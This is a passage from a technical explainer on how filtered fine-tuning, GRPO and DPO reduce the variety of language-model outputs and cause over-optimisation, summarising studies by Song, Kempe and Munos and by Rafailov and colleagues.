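| Small steps, 90% pass | 0.86 | 0.04 | 23 |

By the time 90% of answers pass, D is less likely than it was at the start, even though it always passes. D also scored higher than the other answer, but the filter counts both simply as passes.

This narrowing is not specific to positive-only training. The average of ∇log π over a policy's own samples is zero, so

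E_π[r · ∇log π] = −E_π[(1 − r) · ∇log π]

Reinforcing every pass (the left side) and penalising every failure (the right side) therefore produce the same update for any one prompt, given unlimited fresh samples and no clipping or other adjustments.

Reinforcing right answers and penalising wrong ones have different effects in small batches. Suppose two right answers, C and D, are equally likely, but by chance a batch contains C and not D. Reinforcing C makes it more likely and D less likely. C is then more likely to appear in the next batch, so chance differences can grow. Penalising a wrong answer in the same batch would raise the probabilities of C and D equally. This may help explain why RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO, and why training only on right answers lowered pass@256 in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues.

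Exponential weights preserve the ratio between two answers' probabilities only if their scores are equal. If the model fits the weighted data exactly and each round uses new samples, t rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by t, so small errors in the score compound. For example, if two equally good answers differ in score by 0.05 and β is 0.5, the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other grows by a factor of 1.1 after one round, 2.7 after ten and 7.4 after twenty.

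### Measuring and restoring variety

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) measured the loss of variety during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and counted the training questions each model had solved at least once. For comparison, they drew the same number of samples from the original models, without this training. The trained models solved new questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total than the original models.

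It also produced fewer distinct answers to questions that it had not yet solved. GRPO makes no direct update on a question when every answer is wrong, so this loss of variety must have spread from other questions as the models became more certain on those they could solve. The loss reduced the chance of finding a right answer to the unsolved questions, though some loss of variety is harmless once a model knows the answer.

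Song and colleagues tried rewarding rare answers as a remedy. Their first version added a bonus of 1/√N for an answer the model had already given N times to the same question. This helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. They suspect the bonus encouraged the models to keep returning to answers already known to be wrong.

Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal until it has appeared four times and a negative one after that. If every answer in a batch is correct, the method removes the bonus so that it doesn't penalise correct answers for being common. A second version penalises answers that repeat within a batch. Across three runs per method, both versions beat plain GRPO on nearly all test measures, from pass@1 to pass@32.

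These bonuses suit mathematics because a program can tell when two final answers are equivalent, and the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. The method does not measure variety in the reasoning behind an answer, and open-ended writing has no comparable list of outcomes to count.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

A model trained with DPO can also produce worse outputs even as its training objective improves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops training on a pair once the model favours the chosen response by a large enough margin. For each method they tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

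With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When β allowed large changes, results often peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the results closely fitted the curve

win rate ≈ d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants. Other researchers had already found a curve of this form for reinforcement learning against a reward model. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), after which further drift does more harm than good. A developer could not find the peak from the training loss, because neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs reliably predicted the win rate.

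The smallest model, with one billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other methods, and the largest model trained with it, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not solve the problem, so longer summaries don't fully explain the decline.

The DPO loss allows this because it compares only responses that appear in the data. Suppose one rater in a dataset prefers response X to response Y, another prefers Y to X, and the two responses start out equally likely. The loss is at its minimum as long as they remain equally likely. Each could have a probability of 50%, or both could be close to zero while an unseen response Z has almost all the probability. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the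 preference data.

Filtered fine-tuning has an advantage here in principle. If the model fits the filtered data exactly, no response can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, and responses outside the selected set do not become more likely at all. The DPO loss sets no such limit. In a real network, however, updates to one response affect others under both methods, so filtered fine-tuning is not guaranteed to be safer.

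The evidence that DPO reduces variety is less direct. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that if one response always wins, the DPO optimum gives it all the probability, whatever the value of β. However, most runs stop before reaching that optimum. The summarisation experiments showed that DPO over-optimises, but they did not measure how varied the outputs were, so they are not evidence that DPO narrows a policy as much as repeated filtering does.
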